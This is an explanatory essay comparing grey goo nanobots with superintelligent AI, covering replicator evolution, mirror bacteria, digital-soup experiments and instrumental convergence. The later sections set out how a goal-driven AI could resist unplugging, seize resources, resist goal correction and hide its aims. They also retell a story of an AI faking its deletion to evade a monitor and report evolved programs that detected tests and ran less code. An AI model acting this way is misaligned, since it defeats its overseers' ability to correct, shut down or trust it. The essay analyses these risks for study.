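A factory needs tiny fabricators, but they don't need to move around or find their own food, so the center concluded that molecular manufacturing carries "absolutely no risk" of producing grey goo by accident. Freitas quotes this without objection. He does expect some accidents, and compares the response they would need to a fire service, but he considers them a smaller problem than deliberate misuse.

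In *You have been 'grey gooed'*, Drexler (2004) called grey goo an "obsolete distraction" because nobody would have a reason to do such difficult engineering. In the same article he wrote that physical law does not forbid runaway replication. These statements are compatible, but newspapers did not distinguish between them, and readers could easily conclude that Drexler had declared grey goo impossible when he had only argued that it was unnecessary.

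Freitas wrote that self-replicating nanobots that live in the open may be inefficient and pointless, but that this doesn't mean nobody can or will build them. People write computer viruses just because they can. He wanted governments to ban free-living replicators and allow the factories.

The claim that nobody would have a reason to build such a replicator has a further weakness. Freitas mentions in a footnote that the first living thing patented as a product of genetic engineering was an oil-eating bacterium, which General Electric hoped to use against pollution. A customer would want an organism for that job to feed on what it finds and multiply until the oil is gone. A company could have the same honest reason to build a nanobot that cleans soil or attacks weeds. It would then design the most dangerous features on purpose, and an accident would only require the machine to eat something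 its makers had not expected. The case against accidental grey goo is convincing for factories, but it does not cover machines that people intend to release.

### What bacteria prove

Bacteria show that all five capabilities on the center's list can fit within about a micrometre, at least in water. A bacterium moves, protects itself, carries its own instructions, digests food and builds copies of itself.

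Bacteria also copy themselves fast enough. *Escherichia coli* can divide every 20 minutes in good conditions. One cell weighs about 10⁻¹⁵ kilograms, so it would need 102 doublings, or 34 hours, to match Freitas's estimate for the mass of all living things. Bacteria have never come close to doing this in more than three billion years, because they run out of food, other microbes poison or eat them, and viruses kill them in vast numbers.

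Some critics of the grey goo scenario conclude that existing life is the best defense against it. Evolution has produced an enormous number of designs, and whatever works well for a small machine living on sunlight, soil or flesh is probably already in use. They argue that a nanobot no better than a bacterium would lose to bacteria, so a designer would have to build a replicator that could beat organisms that have been competing since before animals existed.

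The argument deserves some weight, particularly against the assumption that an engineer's first working nanobot would overcome all competition. But it has a gap, because evolution can reach a design only through small steps that each leave an organism able to survive, while a designer can change many parts at once. No animal has wheels with axles, for instance, yet wheels work very well on roads.

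Existing organisms also compete well mainly against familiar rivals. In the first half of the twentieth century, an ordinary fungus from Asia, which nobody had designed, killed billions of American chestnut trees because they had not evolved alongside it and had almost no resistance. The fungus did not consume the biosphere, and most cases of green goo wouldn't either, since a living replicator still has to find food, tolerate the climate and avoid whatever learns to eat it. But even Freitas, who is optimistic about replicators, concedes that the biosphere needs time to adapt to new ones and that people may have to step in to prevent severe damage. Although bacteria and beetles would survive a green goo that destroyed a few major crops over decades, it would still be a catastrophe.

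### Mirror bacteria

The hardest case for the argument from competition is a bacterium that its natural enemies might not be able to attack. Many molecules come in two forms that are mirror images, like a left and a right glove. Living things nearly always use only one. The amino acids in their proteins are left-handed, and the sugars in their DNA are right-handed. A *mirror bacterium*, which no one has made, would use the opposite forms throughout. Its internal chemistry should work normally because its parts would fit one another, but those parts would not fit the molecules of other living things.

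In December 2024, the synthetic biologist Katarzyna Adamala, who had once worked towards making a mirror cell, and 37 other scientists published a warning in *Science*, "Confronting Risks of Mirror Life", along with a technical report of about 300 pages. They argue that most of the checks on bacteria depend on molecules that fit together. A virus that infects bacteria needs the cell's machinery to copy itself, but a mirror cell's machinery could not read an ordinary virus's genes. Microbes that eat bacteria might fail to recognize or digest a mirror cell.

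The immune systems of people, animals and plants might fail for the same reason. They detect many bacteria by the shapes of molecules on the bacteria's surface. In humans, immune cells also use enzymes to cut up a microbe's proteins and then display the pieces, which prompts other cells to produce antibodies. These enzymes cut mirror proteins poorly or not at all. Adamala and her colleagues feared that an infection could therefore grow almost unopposed in many species at once.

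Mirror bacteria would have a serious handicap, because most of the sugars and amino acids in nature would have the wrong handedness for them. They could use simple nutrients that have no handedness, but they would probably grow slowly. Slow growth may not be enough to stop a replicator with few enemies, because a population grows at the rate at which its members divide minus the rate at which they die. Suppose ordinary bacteria divide once a day and enemies kill them just as fast, so their numbers stay level. Mirror bacteria that divided once every ten days and almost never died would double every ten days. From one cell, 102 doublings would take less than three years, although the bacteria would run out of food long before the last of these.

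Almost every step of this argument is open to doubt, because no one can test it without making mirror bacteria. Some immune defenses do not depend on handedness, but nobody knows how well they would work alone. Mirror bacteria also might not find enough to eat in soil, in seawater or inside a body. Adamala and her colleagues acknowledged such uncertainties, and thought that making a mirror bacterium would take at least a decade and a great deal of money. Ting Zhu, a Chinese biochemist who makes mirror-image molecules, argued in *Nature* in 2025 that mirror life is still a distant prospect and that fear of it should not stop research on the molecules, which could lead to useful drugs.

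These positions are closer than they sound. The 2024 warning called on scientists not to create mirror bacteria, even with built-in safeguards, and on funders not to support attempts to do so, unless strong evidence showed that the danger was much smaller than it appears. It did not call for an end to work on mirror molecules. In 2025, researchers met at the Institut Pasteur in Paris to discuss the risks, and UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee recommended a precautionary worldwide moratorium on making mirror cells. The recommendation does not bind any government, but limiting it to cells is sensible because a mirror-image drug released into the environment will not replicate.

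## Whether a swarm of machines would evolve

Bacteria evolve as they copy themselves, and many have become resistant to drugs that once killed them reliably. If a swarm of machines also evolved, it could gain abilities its makers never gave it, as the nanobots in *Prey* do, and a weapon that worked against it might fail a week later. A swarm that could not evolve would be only as dangerous as its design allowed, and all its machines would share the same weaknesses.

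Something that copies itself does not necessarily evolve. Whether it does, and how fast, depends on quantities we can at least estimate.

### Price's equation

Price's equation, named after the geneticist George Price, gives the change in a population's average trait from one generation to the next. In its simplest form it is

Δz̄ = cov(w, z)

Here z is the trait, such as the thickness of a nanobot's shell, and w is relative fitness, meaning the number of descendants an individual leaves divided by the average number. The covariance measures how much the two vary together. It is the average, over all individuals, of each one's difference from the average fitness multiplied by its difference from the average trait.

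Suppose there are four nanobots. Three have shells 200 nanometres thick. The fourth has a 100-nanometre shell and copies itself twice as fast because it has less to build, so it becomes four machines in the time each of the others takes to become two. The average shell is 175 nanometres thick and the average number of descendants is 2.5, which gives the three ordinary machines a relative fitness of 0.8 and the fourth 1.6. The covariance is

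[3 × (−0.2) × 25 + 0.6 × (−75)] / 4 = −15

The average should therefore fall by 15 nanometres, to 160. Counting the machines confirms this, since six now have shells of 200 nanometres and four have shells of 100.

This form of the equation assumes that copies inherit the trait exactly. Suppose instead that the fourth machine's shell was thin only because of an assembly fault, and that its three copies had normal shells. Only one machine in ten would then have a thin shell, and the average would rise to 190. The thin shell would be just as useful to the machine that had it, but the population would not evolve towards thin shells.

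### Why copying is not enough

In *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, Yudkowsky (2007) used the equation to answer Perry Metzger, who had predicted that natural selection would continue indefinitely. Metzger thought limited resources and competitors able to pass on their characteristics were enough to produce selection pressure. Yudkowsky objected that Metzger had not shown how much pressure there would be.

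Corporations, for example, compete, sometimes go bankrupt and occasionally create new companies. But a new company resembles its parent only loosely, so any advantage blurs away within a few generations. DNA is copied far more faithfully, with about one error per hundred million letters in each generation, and this gives evolution time to build one improvement on another. Yudkowsky concluded that evolution will produce complex adaptations if all of these conditions hold:

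- there are things that replicate;
- they vary substantially in their characteristics;
- they vary substantially in how much they reproduce;
- the link between those characteristics and reproduction persists;
- descendants inherit the characteristics accurately over many generations;
- new individuals frequently make up a significant share of the breeding population;
- all of this remains true through many rounds.

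The list gives sufficient conditions for complex adaptations, but the argument that nanobots would not evolve holds only if most of those conditions are also necessary. Assuming they are necessary seems reasonable for complex adaptations, but much less so for simple changes.

Yudkowsky thought nanobots would not meet several of the conditions. Even if their instructions never changed, they might inherit an assembly fault. A robot arm might fail to pick up a particular carbon atom while building an arm for its offspring, and the missing atom might make the new arm fail in the same way. He called such a fault a prion, after the misfolded proteins that make other proteins misfold. He then supposed that the fault was useful because, with one less atom to attach, the machine replicated in 999.99999 seconds instead of 1,000.

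The fault would correlate perfectly with faster copying, but it would increase speed so little that the covariance would be almost zero. If one of two otherwise identical machines had the fault, its descendants would outnumber the other's by less than one part in a million after the 109 doublings needed to consume the biosphere. The fault would need about 2 billion generations to spread from one machine in a million to half the population.

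A swarm would not go through enough generations for a gene with a small advantage to spread. Yudkowsky says a gene with a 3 percent advantage needs 768 generations, seven times as many as the swarm would have before it ran out of carbon. After that, hardly any new machines would appear, because the old ones would be made of durable diamond and would not need replacing. He found this the most frightening thing about grey goo, since it could eat the Earth and then "nothing interesting would happen afterward".

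His example makes the advantage about as small as possible. A fault that left out a whole component might cut the replication time by 10 percent. If the fault arose when there were about 1,000 machines, and only copying speed limited growth, about two-thirds of the final swarm would have it. But few machines could do without a component that large.

The argument about resources has a bigger gap, because it applies only to a swarm that wins quickly. If defenders kept destroying machines without eliminating the swarm, the survivors would keep replacing the losses. At 1,000 seconds per copy, 768 generations would take about nine days. Farmers breed resistant insects in a similar way when they spray a field and leave a few survivors. A partly successful defense could therefore supply the repeated deaths and births that Yudkowsky's nanobots lack, although the machines would still need heritable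 variation to evolve.

### Instructions that one wrong bit would scramble

A designer could try to prevent such variations. The Foresight Institute's *Foresight Guidelines*, which grew out of a February 1999 workshop, recommend that any device carrying the instructions for its own manufacture encrypt them so that any copying error "will randomize its blueprint".

The machine would decrypt its instructions to build a copy, but give the copy the encrypted version. One wrong bit in ordinary instructions might produce a machine with one slightly different part, but with suitable encryption it would turn all of the decrypted instructions into nonsense, and the machine could not build anything that worked. Every machine that could still reproduce would then carry the same instructions. The trait would not vary, so its covariance with fitness in Price's equation would be zero.

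The form of a machine's instructions also affects how easily it could evolve. Freitas and Merkle explain that von Neumann wanted his machines to be able to evolve, so he preferred a list of building steps, like a recipe, to a description of the finished parts, like a blueprint. Changing an early step in a recipe can transform the whole product, while changing a late step may only adjust a detail, and evolution can use both kinds of change. Freitas and Merkle therefore suggest that a designer who wants to prevent evolution should use a blueprint. They also quote Drexler's view that mechanical replicators are brittle compared with living ones, and that building one capable of evolving would be "a distinct and challenging goal".

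This is a good argument that replicating machines are not bound to evolve, but a weaker reason to predict that they won't, because someone has to choose the safe design. One reader of Yudkowsky's essay doubted that people would choose it, since an encrypted machine has to keep decrypting its instructions and cannot adapt to new enemies or surroundings. A company might accept these drawbacks in a product it wanted to control, but an attacker might not.

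Another reader asked why a simpler safeguard would not be enough. A machine could calculate a checksum, a short number derived from its instructions, and refuse to build if the number was wrong. A reply in the comments explained that encryption is safer because an error might disable the checksum test and leave the rest of the machine working, whereas a machine with a broken decryption routine could not read its instructions and so could not reproduce.

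### A broken stop switch

In the best reply to Yudkowsky in the comments, the commenter accepts that his conditions may be necessary for complex structures, but points out that a simple change could be enough for a disaster. Suppose people build nanobots that replicate until a separate circuit shuts replication off. If an error in one machine's code leaves its offspring without a working circuit, they will keep replicating after the others stop. The offspring need no new abilities to consume the biosphere, because the original machines already had the necessary ones.

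Price's equation predicts a large change in the population here. Suppose a million machines have stopped copying themselves and one machine without a stop switch continues. After 20 doublings, which take less than six hours at 1,000 seconds per copy, it will have about a million descendants, and about half the population will lack a stop switch.

A copying error that disables the switch would also be likely unless the designers took precautions. A kilogram of Freitas's smallest replicators contains about 6 × 10¹⁷ machines. If a single wrong letter could disable the switch, and the machines copied that letter only as accurately as cells copy DNA, the error would occur about 6 billion times while the swarm grew to one kilogram.

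Engineers know how to reduce this problem. If each machine stored five separate copies of its instructions and followed the majority version, an error would get through only if at least three copies were wrong in the same place. At the same error rate, that would happen about once in 10²³ replications. Encryption would also help, because an error in the code for the switch would ruin the rest of the instructions. If the switch broke in one machine's body but not in its instructions, the machine would make about 86 extra copies a day, though each would have a working switch. The reply therefore shows that a swarm can become dangerous without much evolution, but it does not refute the case for encryption.

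### Software that spreads between machines

Another reader worried more about the nanobots' software than their hardware. If the machines can exchange programs, a program can spread without new machines being built. Copying it takes no carbon, and it gets the space it needs by overwriting an older program. Programs could therefore go through many generations in a swarm that had stopped growing, so Yudkowsky's resource limit would not apply to them. If passing on a program took one second, 768 generations would take about 13 minutes.

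The reader imagined a "half-intelligent virus" reaching the software that controls fabrication. After that, a change in the programs could also change the machines' bodies. Encrypting each machine's blueprint would not prevent this if the machine also accepted unchecked programs from its neighbors. Making the software permanently unchangeable could reduce the danger, but then no one could correct it later.

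Computer viruses are the obvious precedent, and so far a reassuring one. Although they have spread through networks for decades, their important improvements have come from people rather than from evolution. Programs that evolve exist, but researchers have had to build special environments for them.

### Tierra

In *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (1991), the biologist Thomas Ray described an early system of self-copying programs, a simulated computer called Tierra. He started it with one handwritten program of 80 instructions that only copied itself. The memory held 60,000 instructions, and each program had its own simulated processor. No program could write over another's protected space, but it could read and run the code there. When the memory was about 80 percent full, a part of the system called the "reaper" began deleting programs, generally the oldest and those that had made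 the most errors.

Ray also designed the system to make copying errors. It flipped about one bit for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied, so 3 to 8 percent of the first program's offspring contained an error.

Parasites usually appeared within a few million instructions, or roughly ten generations. One kind began with a single wrong bit. The original program found its end by searching for a marker, and the error made the marker at the start of its copying routine match the one at the program's end. The altered program therefore measured itself as 45 instructions long and copied only that much. Its offspring had no copying routine, but they could copy themselves by running a nearby program's routine. They reproduced faster because they were shorter, and they eventually became so common that many could not find a host.

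Programs resistant to these parasites then became common, and a new parasite evolved that got around the resistance. Programs that Ray called hyper-parasites evolved later. When a parasite tried to use a hyper-parasite's copying routine, the hyper-parasite took over the parasite's processor and used it to copy itself, which drove the parasites to extinction. Some of the hyper-parasites' descendants could reproduce only next to similar programs, and cheats with 27 instructions evolved that exploited them. According to Messenger, a University of Delaware publication, the smallest program had 22 instructions and reproduced almost six times as fast as the original.

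Tierra supports both sides of the argument. The first parasite is like a nanobot with a broken stop switch, because one error removed a part and the loss was an advantage. The later contests are closer to the complex adaptations that Yudkowsky had in mind, and they happened in a world that met all of his conditions. The reaper constantly killed programs, and Ray introduced errors into them. He had also designed their language, which had only 32 instructions, so that programs could survive many of those errors.

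A swarm that makes too many copying errors cannot evolve for long either. Two communities of programs died out after the programs grew to between 700 and 1,400 instructions while the error rate stayed the same. Programs of that length contained so many errors that few could produce fertile offspring.

Ray used a simulated computer partly because he worried that programs evolving in real machine code might become viruses that people could not eradicate. But he also used one because he suspected that such programs could not evolve much anyway, since almost any random change to ordinary machine code stops a program from working.

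### Replicators from random bytes

More recent experiments suggest that Ray was too pessimistic about machine code. In *Computational Life* (2024), Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues started with no replicator. They filled a simulated "soup" with 131,072 programs of 64 random bytes each, using a simple language in which only ten of the 256 possible bytes are instructions. In each round, the system joined programs in random pairs, ran each pair as a single program, and separated them again. A program could alter itself or its partner, but the system did not reward it for anything.

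In 40 percent of runs, programs that copied themselves over their partners came to dominate the soup within 16,000 rounds. This happened about as often when the researchers turned off random mutation, so they concluded that replicators arose mainly because the programs modified themselves and one another.

*BFF* (Knierim, Versari and colleagues, 2026) revised that conclusion. Two years earlier, the researchers could recognize a replicator only after it had taken over, but a new test let them detect one as soon as it appeared. They compared the soup with randomly generated programs.

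| Source of the programs | Average number tested before the first replicator |
|---|---|
| Programs interacting in a soup | 5 million |
| Random bytes, all equally likely | 29 million |
| Random bytes, half of them instructions | 450,000 |
| The same, with one helpful number added to the instructions | 94,000 |

With the right mixture of bytes, replicators arose by chance alone faster than they did in the soup. They needed interaction between programs only to spread. This makes the original result less mysterious, but also less relevant to nanobots. Replicators in this language can be very short, and each has ready-made memory to write on. In another language, SUBLEQ, the shortest replicator the 2024 team could write took 60 bytes, and none arose in billions of program runs. Nobody should expect a working nanobot of 70 million atoms to assemble itself by luck.

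The replicators' later evolution matters more for swarms than their first appearance. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues also used the instruction set of a real microprocessor, the Z80. The first replicators copied themselves two bytes at a time, but more robust ones later replaced them, using a built-in instruction that copies a whole block of memory. So ordinary machine code can support some evolution. But the conditions were sheltered, because the simulator redirected any attempt to use memory outside the pair of programs. On a real computer, such an attempt might have caused a crash.

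In *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026) then tested whether such programs could evolve to do something besides copy themselves. They divided 524,288 random Z80 programs of 32 bytes each among 32 separate grids and gave each grid a different mathematical formula. A program that calculated its formula correctly was more likely to be paired with another program, but it still had to copy itself without help.

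Over a million rounds, programs evolved that could both copy themselves and solve formulas. Inefficient replicators spread first, and the number of solved formulas fell because their copying code filled all 32 bytes. Replicators that copied in blocks needed only a few bytes for copying, which left room for arithmetic. When the researchers penalized programs for the steps they used during the test, some evolved to detect whether they were being tested and to run less code if they were.

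The researchers also removed the block-copying instruction and its close relatives. Another kind of replicator evolved, which copied itself one byte at a time in a loop. It took over much more slowly, and without the mathematical tasks it had not completely taken over even after ten million rounds. This is the most worrying result for anyone designing a safe replicator, because if a population can evolve, removing its best way of copying may only delay it.

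Isolated populations that were each given a single hard formula consistently failed to solve it, even when partial progress earned a reward. Hard formulas became solvable when programs occasionally met partners from other grids, because an answer to an easy problem could be a step towards solving a harder one. A swarm's surroundings might not offer such steps.

Competition for space can produce cooperation as well as better ways of overwriting rivals. In *Tapes Together Strong* (2026), random programs on a limited energy budget evolved into replicators that did not destroy one another, even when cooperation took several steps.

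These experiments make evolution more plausible in shared software than in hardware. Their programs were easy to copy and often overwritten, and the experiments ran for up to millions of rounds. A network of machines that accepted one another's programs might provide the same conditions. The population of Freitas's nanobots would double only 109 times, and their designer could make almost every inherited hardware error fatal.

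## Copying without a goal, and pursuing a goal by planning

The main difference between grey goo and a dangerous superintelligence is that the superintelligence chooses actions by predicting their results. It can therefore change what it does without being rebuilt, whereas a swarm that cannot evolve will keep doing what its makers built it to do, even after that has stopped working.

A replicator spreads because of how its parts work. A nanobot that digests leaves and builds copies of itself isn't trying to have descendants, any more than a fire is trying to spread. If farmers coat their crops with something the nanobots can't digest, the nanobots will get no further unless a few happen to differ in a way that lets them through. An agent that needed the leaves would look for another way to get them. It might wash off the coating or buy leaves from a farmer who hadn't used it. If it had predicted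 what the farmers would do, it might have sabotaged the coating factory the year before.

### A test for agents

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) turns this idea into a test. It defines an agent, roughly, as a system that would adapt its policy (its rule for choosing actions) if its actions affected the world differently.

Their simplest example is a mouse on the middle one of three icy squares. The mouse can go left or right, but a quarter of the time it slips and ends up on the opposite side. The cheese is on the right 90 percent of the time. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of finding the cheese is

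0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

and if it chooses left, its chance is 0.30. Now suppose someone starts putting the cheese on the left 90 percent of the time, and the mouse has a chance to learn this. A mouse that switches to the left passes the test. A clockwork toy that always rolls right would have found the cheese just as often as the mouse before the change, but it would go on rolling right.

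A nanobot that digests leaves is like the toy. So is a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe, since it would not adapt if the pipe were wider. A thermostat alone isn't an agent either, because if someone altered the heater so that it cooled the room, the thermostat would still switch it on when the room was cold. But Kenton and colleagues point out that designers who knew about the altered heater would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat and its design process together count as an agent. They also say that when a program learns by trial and error, the training process is an agent, but the finished program generally isn't if it can no longer learn.

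By this reasoning, an evolving population of replicators might count as an agent even if no single replicator does, because selection changes the population when its surroundings change. But selection can only favor variants that already exist, and it happens through the others dying or leaving fewer copies. A planner can reject a bad idea without trying it. The test does not distinguish selection from planning, since the mouse may learn about the cheese purely by trial and error. The test is therefore easier to meet than a definition that requires a system to choose actions for their expected effect.

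Even animals with brains do not generally aim to copy themselves. LessWrong Wiki's *Adaptation executors* quotes the evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, who regard organisms as "adaptation-executers" rather than as maximizers of their own reproduction. For example, people who eat too many calories and too few vitamins do not start to find lettuce delicious, because their taste buds still respond as they did when calories were scarce.

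### The paperclip maximizer

The best-known example of a dangerous agent is a superintelligence whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Bostrom used it in 2003 to show that an artificial mind need not have humanlike motives. He imagined that well-meaning programmers might create it through a mistake in its goal system, and that it would turn first the Earth and then more and more of space into paperclip factories. LessWrong's *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")* replaces the paperclips with microscopic squiggles shaped like paperclips. Both versions illustrate that a machine could destroy humanity even if its makers were competent and meant no harm.

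Bostrom (2012) argues in *The Superintelligent Will* that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. He calls this the orthogonality thesis. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to an end, so a very intelligent system need not conclude that making paperclips is pointless. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit of a man who cares about his future pain in the normal way, except that he never cares about pain on a future Tuesday. The man may be irrational, but he could still be an excellent planner. The thesis concerns what is possible, not how likely anyone is to build a paperclip maximizer.

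Grey goo and the paperclip maximizer would leave the Earth in much the same state, with nearly everything turned into one product. But the maximizer would make copies of its machines only when this led to more paperclips. Suppose a machine can make either another machine or a crate of paperclips each day, with unlimited materials, and the maximizer expects someone to stop it after ten days. If it makes only machines for n days and then only paperclips, it gets

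2ⁿ × (10 − n) crates

The planner can make at most 512 crates of paperclips in ten days, by copying itself for eight days and making paperclips for two. If it made paperclips from the start, it would make ten crates. A pure replicator would end with 1,024 machines and no paperclips. For the first eight days, nobody watching the machines could tell the planner from the replicator.

| | Grey goo | Paperclip maximizer |
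|---|---|---|
| Why it spreads | Its construction makes it copy itself | It predicts that more machines will mean more paperclips |
| When something blocks it | It stops there, unless a variant gets through | It looks for another method |
| Early signs | Heat, waste gases and missing vegetation | Possibly none, if it expects people to interfere |
| How it might fail | It runs out of food or overheats, or defenders find a weakness that all the machines share | It makes a bad prediction, lacks some resource, or meets an equally capable opponent |

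### Why an agent might resist, acquire and hide

*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) argues that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain tendencies "unless explicitly counteracted". Bostrom's version, the instrumental convergence thesis, is that some intermediate goals are useful for such a wide range of final goals that many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. He thinks the word "drive" is misleading because it suggests an urge. He points out that most people have good reasons to file a tax return, but we wouldn't normally say they have a drive to do it.

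Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, explains the reasoning with a robot whose only goal is to win as many chess games as possible against good players. Suppose someone tries to unplug the robot when it expects to win 1,000 more games if it stays on. Trying to stop the person would take the time of 50 games and has a one in ten chance of working. Resisting is then worth 0.1 × 950 = 95 expected wins, compared with none if the robot lets itself be unplugged, and nothing in its goal counts against hurting the person.

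The answer changes if the robot has something to lose. If the person only wanted to switch it off for a day, but would scrap it after a failed attack, the robot would lose a few games by cooperating and about 900 by fighting. An agent's reason to cooperate or fight therefore depends on its situation as well as its goal.

Omohundro applies the same reasoning to resources. More computing power would improve the robot's play, and money would buy chess books and tutors, so the robot would have a reason to break into computers and rob banks. It would also have a reason to copy itself and spread the copies out, so that losing one would matter less, but it would replicate only because this helped it win at chess.

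An agent also has a reason to resist correction. If someone tried to make the chess robot play checkers as well, it would expect to play less chess and would try to prevent the change. The same argument can be reassuring when the goal is friendly. Bostrom pointed out in 2003 that a superintelligence with such a goal would have no reason to give it up, since doing so would make the goal less likely to be achieved. An agent might still adopt a new goal, such as keeping its promises, so that others will trade with it, and Omohundro thinks a defeated system would accept some changes to its goals to avoid destruction.

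Hiding follows from the same reasoning. Bostrom imagines a superintelligence that wants only to calculate the digits of pi and behaves well because cooperating with people gets it more digits. If destroying humanity ever became a better way to get digits, its behavior would change at once. Its earlier good conduct, though real, would not have been evidence of a good goal.

In the short story *The Last Paperclip*, a lonely programmer asks a powerful AI for paperclips but forgets to include the code that gives it human values. The AI could print a few million paperclips immediately, but it predicts that its owner would object and that a much stronger AI, which protects humanity, would notice. So it makes one box of paperclips, appears to delete itself and hides the data it needs to rebuild itself. It does so 44 years later, when its owner's ship is more than two light years from the nearest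 monitor. The story shows what hiding would involve, but it is not evidence that a real system would do it.

A swarm has none of these reasons. *Grey Goo Requires AI* argues that most self-replicating machines would be so dumb that you could pick one up and scrap it "without any resistance", and concludes that there is very little danger of grey goo unless the machines evolve general intelligence. The point about one machine is fair, but the conclusion doesn't follow. A single locust does little to defend itself either, but a billion of them can still destroy a farmer's crops. A swarm can survive an attack because it has many members or because they have tough shells. A designer could also program the machines to lie dormant when they detect a certain chemical. This would look like hiding, but defenders who discovered the chemical could use it to keep the swarm dormant.

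These arguments describe ideal agents, not the observed behavior of real systems. Bostrom adds that the reasons are less clear for an agent with rivals of similar power, and that an agent without easy ways to gather and use resources may not find it worthwhile to seek more. He also claims to predict only the kinds of intermediate goals an agent would pursue, not its actions. The farmers in the earlier example could expect the agent to look for another way to get leaves, but they might not know which one.

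### How much has to go wrong

To build grey goo, engineers would have to give a tiny machine a specific and difficult set of abilities, including breaking down materials it finds in the open and turning them into complete copies of itself. Most mistakes would only make the machine worse at this. For example, a nanobot with a missing arm or a faulty digestive system would probably fail to reproduce. Some mistakes would be dangerous, such as a broken stop switch or a tendency to consume the wrong material, but only in a machine that could already replicate in the wild, and its designers would know to worry about that ability.

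People who fear superintelligence often argue that its designers would have much less room for error, because almost any mistake in its goals could be fatal. A random fault usually makes a nanobot work less well, but an AI with the wrong goal can be just as good at planning as one with the right goal.

Bostrom's 2003 paper gives several examples of such mistakes. The makers might design the system to serve only themselves, or accidentally give it a pointless goal such as making paperclips. More subtly, the system might create a world that people would now choose but where something essential to a good life has been permanently lost. People might survive in that world, so a disaster caused by superintelligence need not resemble grey goo.

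The claim that almost any mistake would be fatal needs four premises:

1. The system can get what it aims at even if people oppose it.
2. It pursues its goal without limit, so it always has a use for more resources.
3. Even a small difference between its goal and what people want leaves out something they can't do without.
4. Nobody can correct the goal once the system is running.

If all four premises are true, the conclusion is hard to avoid, because the system would eventually find a way to serve its goal better by using the land, energy and materials that people need to live. Each premise can be disputed.

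The premise about power holds only if no rival can stop the system. Bostrom's strongest claims are about a superintelligence with no serious opponents, and he accepts that competition would complicate them. Several systems of similar ability might restrain one another, although they could also fight over resources that people need.

A designer could try to give the system a limited goal, so that it has no use for unlimited resources. Bostrom considers an agent that only has to make 32 paperclips. If it maximizes its expected success, it could keep gathering resources to check that it has made 32 good ones, since there is always some chance of a mistake. But it has reason to keep checking forever only if its goal includes no penalty for checking. Suppose the agent begins with a 10 percent chance of having made a mistake, and each check removes nine-tenths of the remaining risk. If the penalty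 for each check is a billionth of the value of success, the agent should stop after eight checks. So even a tiny penalty can prevent it from gathering resources without limit, provided the designers have included the penalty in the goal and the agent can't find a way around it.

The premise about small differences is the hardest to judge. A superintelligence that cared about everything people care about, but liked blue buildings slightly too much, would presumably just give us too many blue buildings. One that cared about health and safety but not freedom might keep everyone comfortable but confined. How bad a mistake is depends on what the goal omits and how far the system pushes everything else. Counting possible goals doesn't tell us which mistakes are likely, because designers don't choose goals at random. But good intentions may not be enough, since Bostrom thinks it would probably be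 easier to build a superintelligence that only wants to calculate pi than one that values human welfare.

Finally, designers could find and correct mistakes in weaker systems before building a powerful one, which is how engineers make most machines safer. This works less well if a system can recognize a test and has a reason to pass it, though a weak planner may be bad at hiding its goal. The danger would be greatest if a system became both powerful and good at hiding its goal before anyone had corrected it.

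The claim is therefore strongest for a system that pursues unlimited amounts of something and whose makers get only one attempt, and much weaker for a system with limited aims that people can still change.

### What happens after the Earth

In *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, Yudkowsky feared that nothing interesting would happen after grey goo consumed the Earth. He thought the Sun might die before the machines completed even one generation. A commenter found this oddly reassuring, because goo that could not already leave the planet never would, and another civilization could "step up before the last star burns out". The commenter was more afraid of an unfriendly AI, which could consume the universe.

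The comparison makes no difference to the people on Earth, but it matters if there are others elsewhere in the universe or if life might start again there. Goo could also leave the planet by accident, since asteroid strikes have thrown rocks from Mars to Earth. But a nanobot that traveled this way would have to survive the journey and land somewhere it could feed, and one designed to eat living things would find nothing to eat on a lifeless planet.

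A superintelligence could plan the journey. Bostrom expects that one with no serious rivals would probably develop von Neumann probes, spacecraft that repair and copy themselves. It would only have to launch one successful probe, whose descendants could settle much of the reachable universe. He argues that even a superintelligence that cared only about its home planet would have a reason to send probes, because it could use the extra material for computers and defenses. Its territory would grow roughly as a sphere until the expansion of the universe carried the remaining galaxies out of reach.

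A self-replicating probe could spread through the galaxy without superintelligence, or any understanding at all, if it could mine ordinary asteroids, copy itself and travel between stars. The Milky Way has at least 100 billion stars, and one probe could become that many in about 37 doublings. Travel would take far longer than copying. At a tenth of the speed of light, a probe would need a million years to cross the galaxy's 100,000 light years. If its descendants stopped every 10 light years and spent a year building copies, the stops would add 1 percent to the travel time.

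A mindless replicator can reach as far as a superintelligence if it has the right equipment. Designing that equipment is the difficult part, and a simple probe would fail wherever it met conditions its designers had not foreseen. A superintelligence could redesign the next probe after each failure.

Probes might also evolve more easily than nanobots on Earth, because they would keep reaching unused material. The journey across the galaxy would take 10,000 generations, far more than the 768 in Yudkowsky's example of a spreading gene. Another commenter on his essay mentioned the economist Robin Hanson's idea of colonizers that "burn the cosmic commons", using up resources to expand. Such colonizers could begin as a tiny minority and still dominate the frontier, without becoming any more complex. If each hop takes 100 years, and most probes stay 100 years at each stop but a few leave after 50,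 then after a million years the slower probes will have traveled 50,000 light years and the faster ones nearly 67,000. Only the faster probes will be at the frontier, even though none of them planned to get there first.

A superintelligence's future might not be dull either, though that may not console someone who cares more about people than about interesting events. *The Last Paperclip* was written to make the best case that an AI without human values could still be interesting, not to recommend building one. Its paperclip maker fights a war across the galaxy, and parts of it fight something like religious wars over the best design for a probe.

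### Cases between a replicator and an agent

An ant colony can seem like a single mind when it settles on the shorter path to food. If an experimenter swaps the paths before the ants start, the colony will usually choose the other one, so it adapts in the way that Kenton and colleagues require of an agent. But following trails can also trap the colony on a longer path or bring it more poisoned bait. The colony behaves like an agent when it chooses between paths, but not when someone is trying to trick it. Calling it a mind is misleading because it leads people to expect the colony to handle new problems as well as it chooses between paths.

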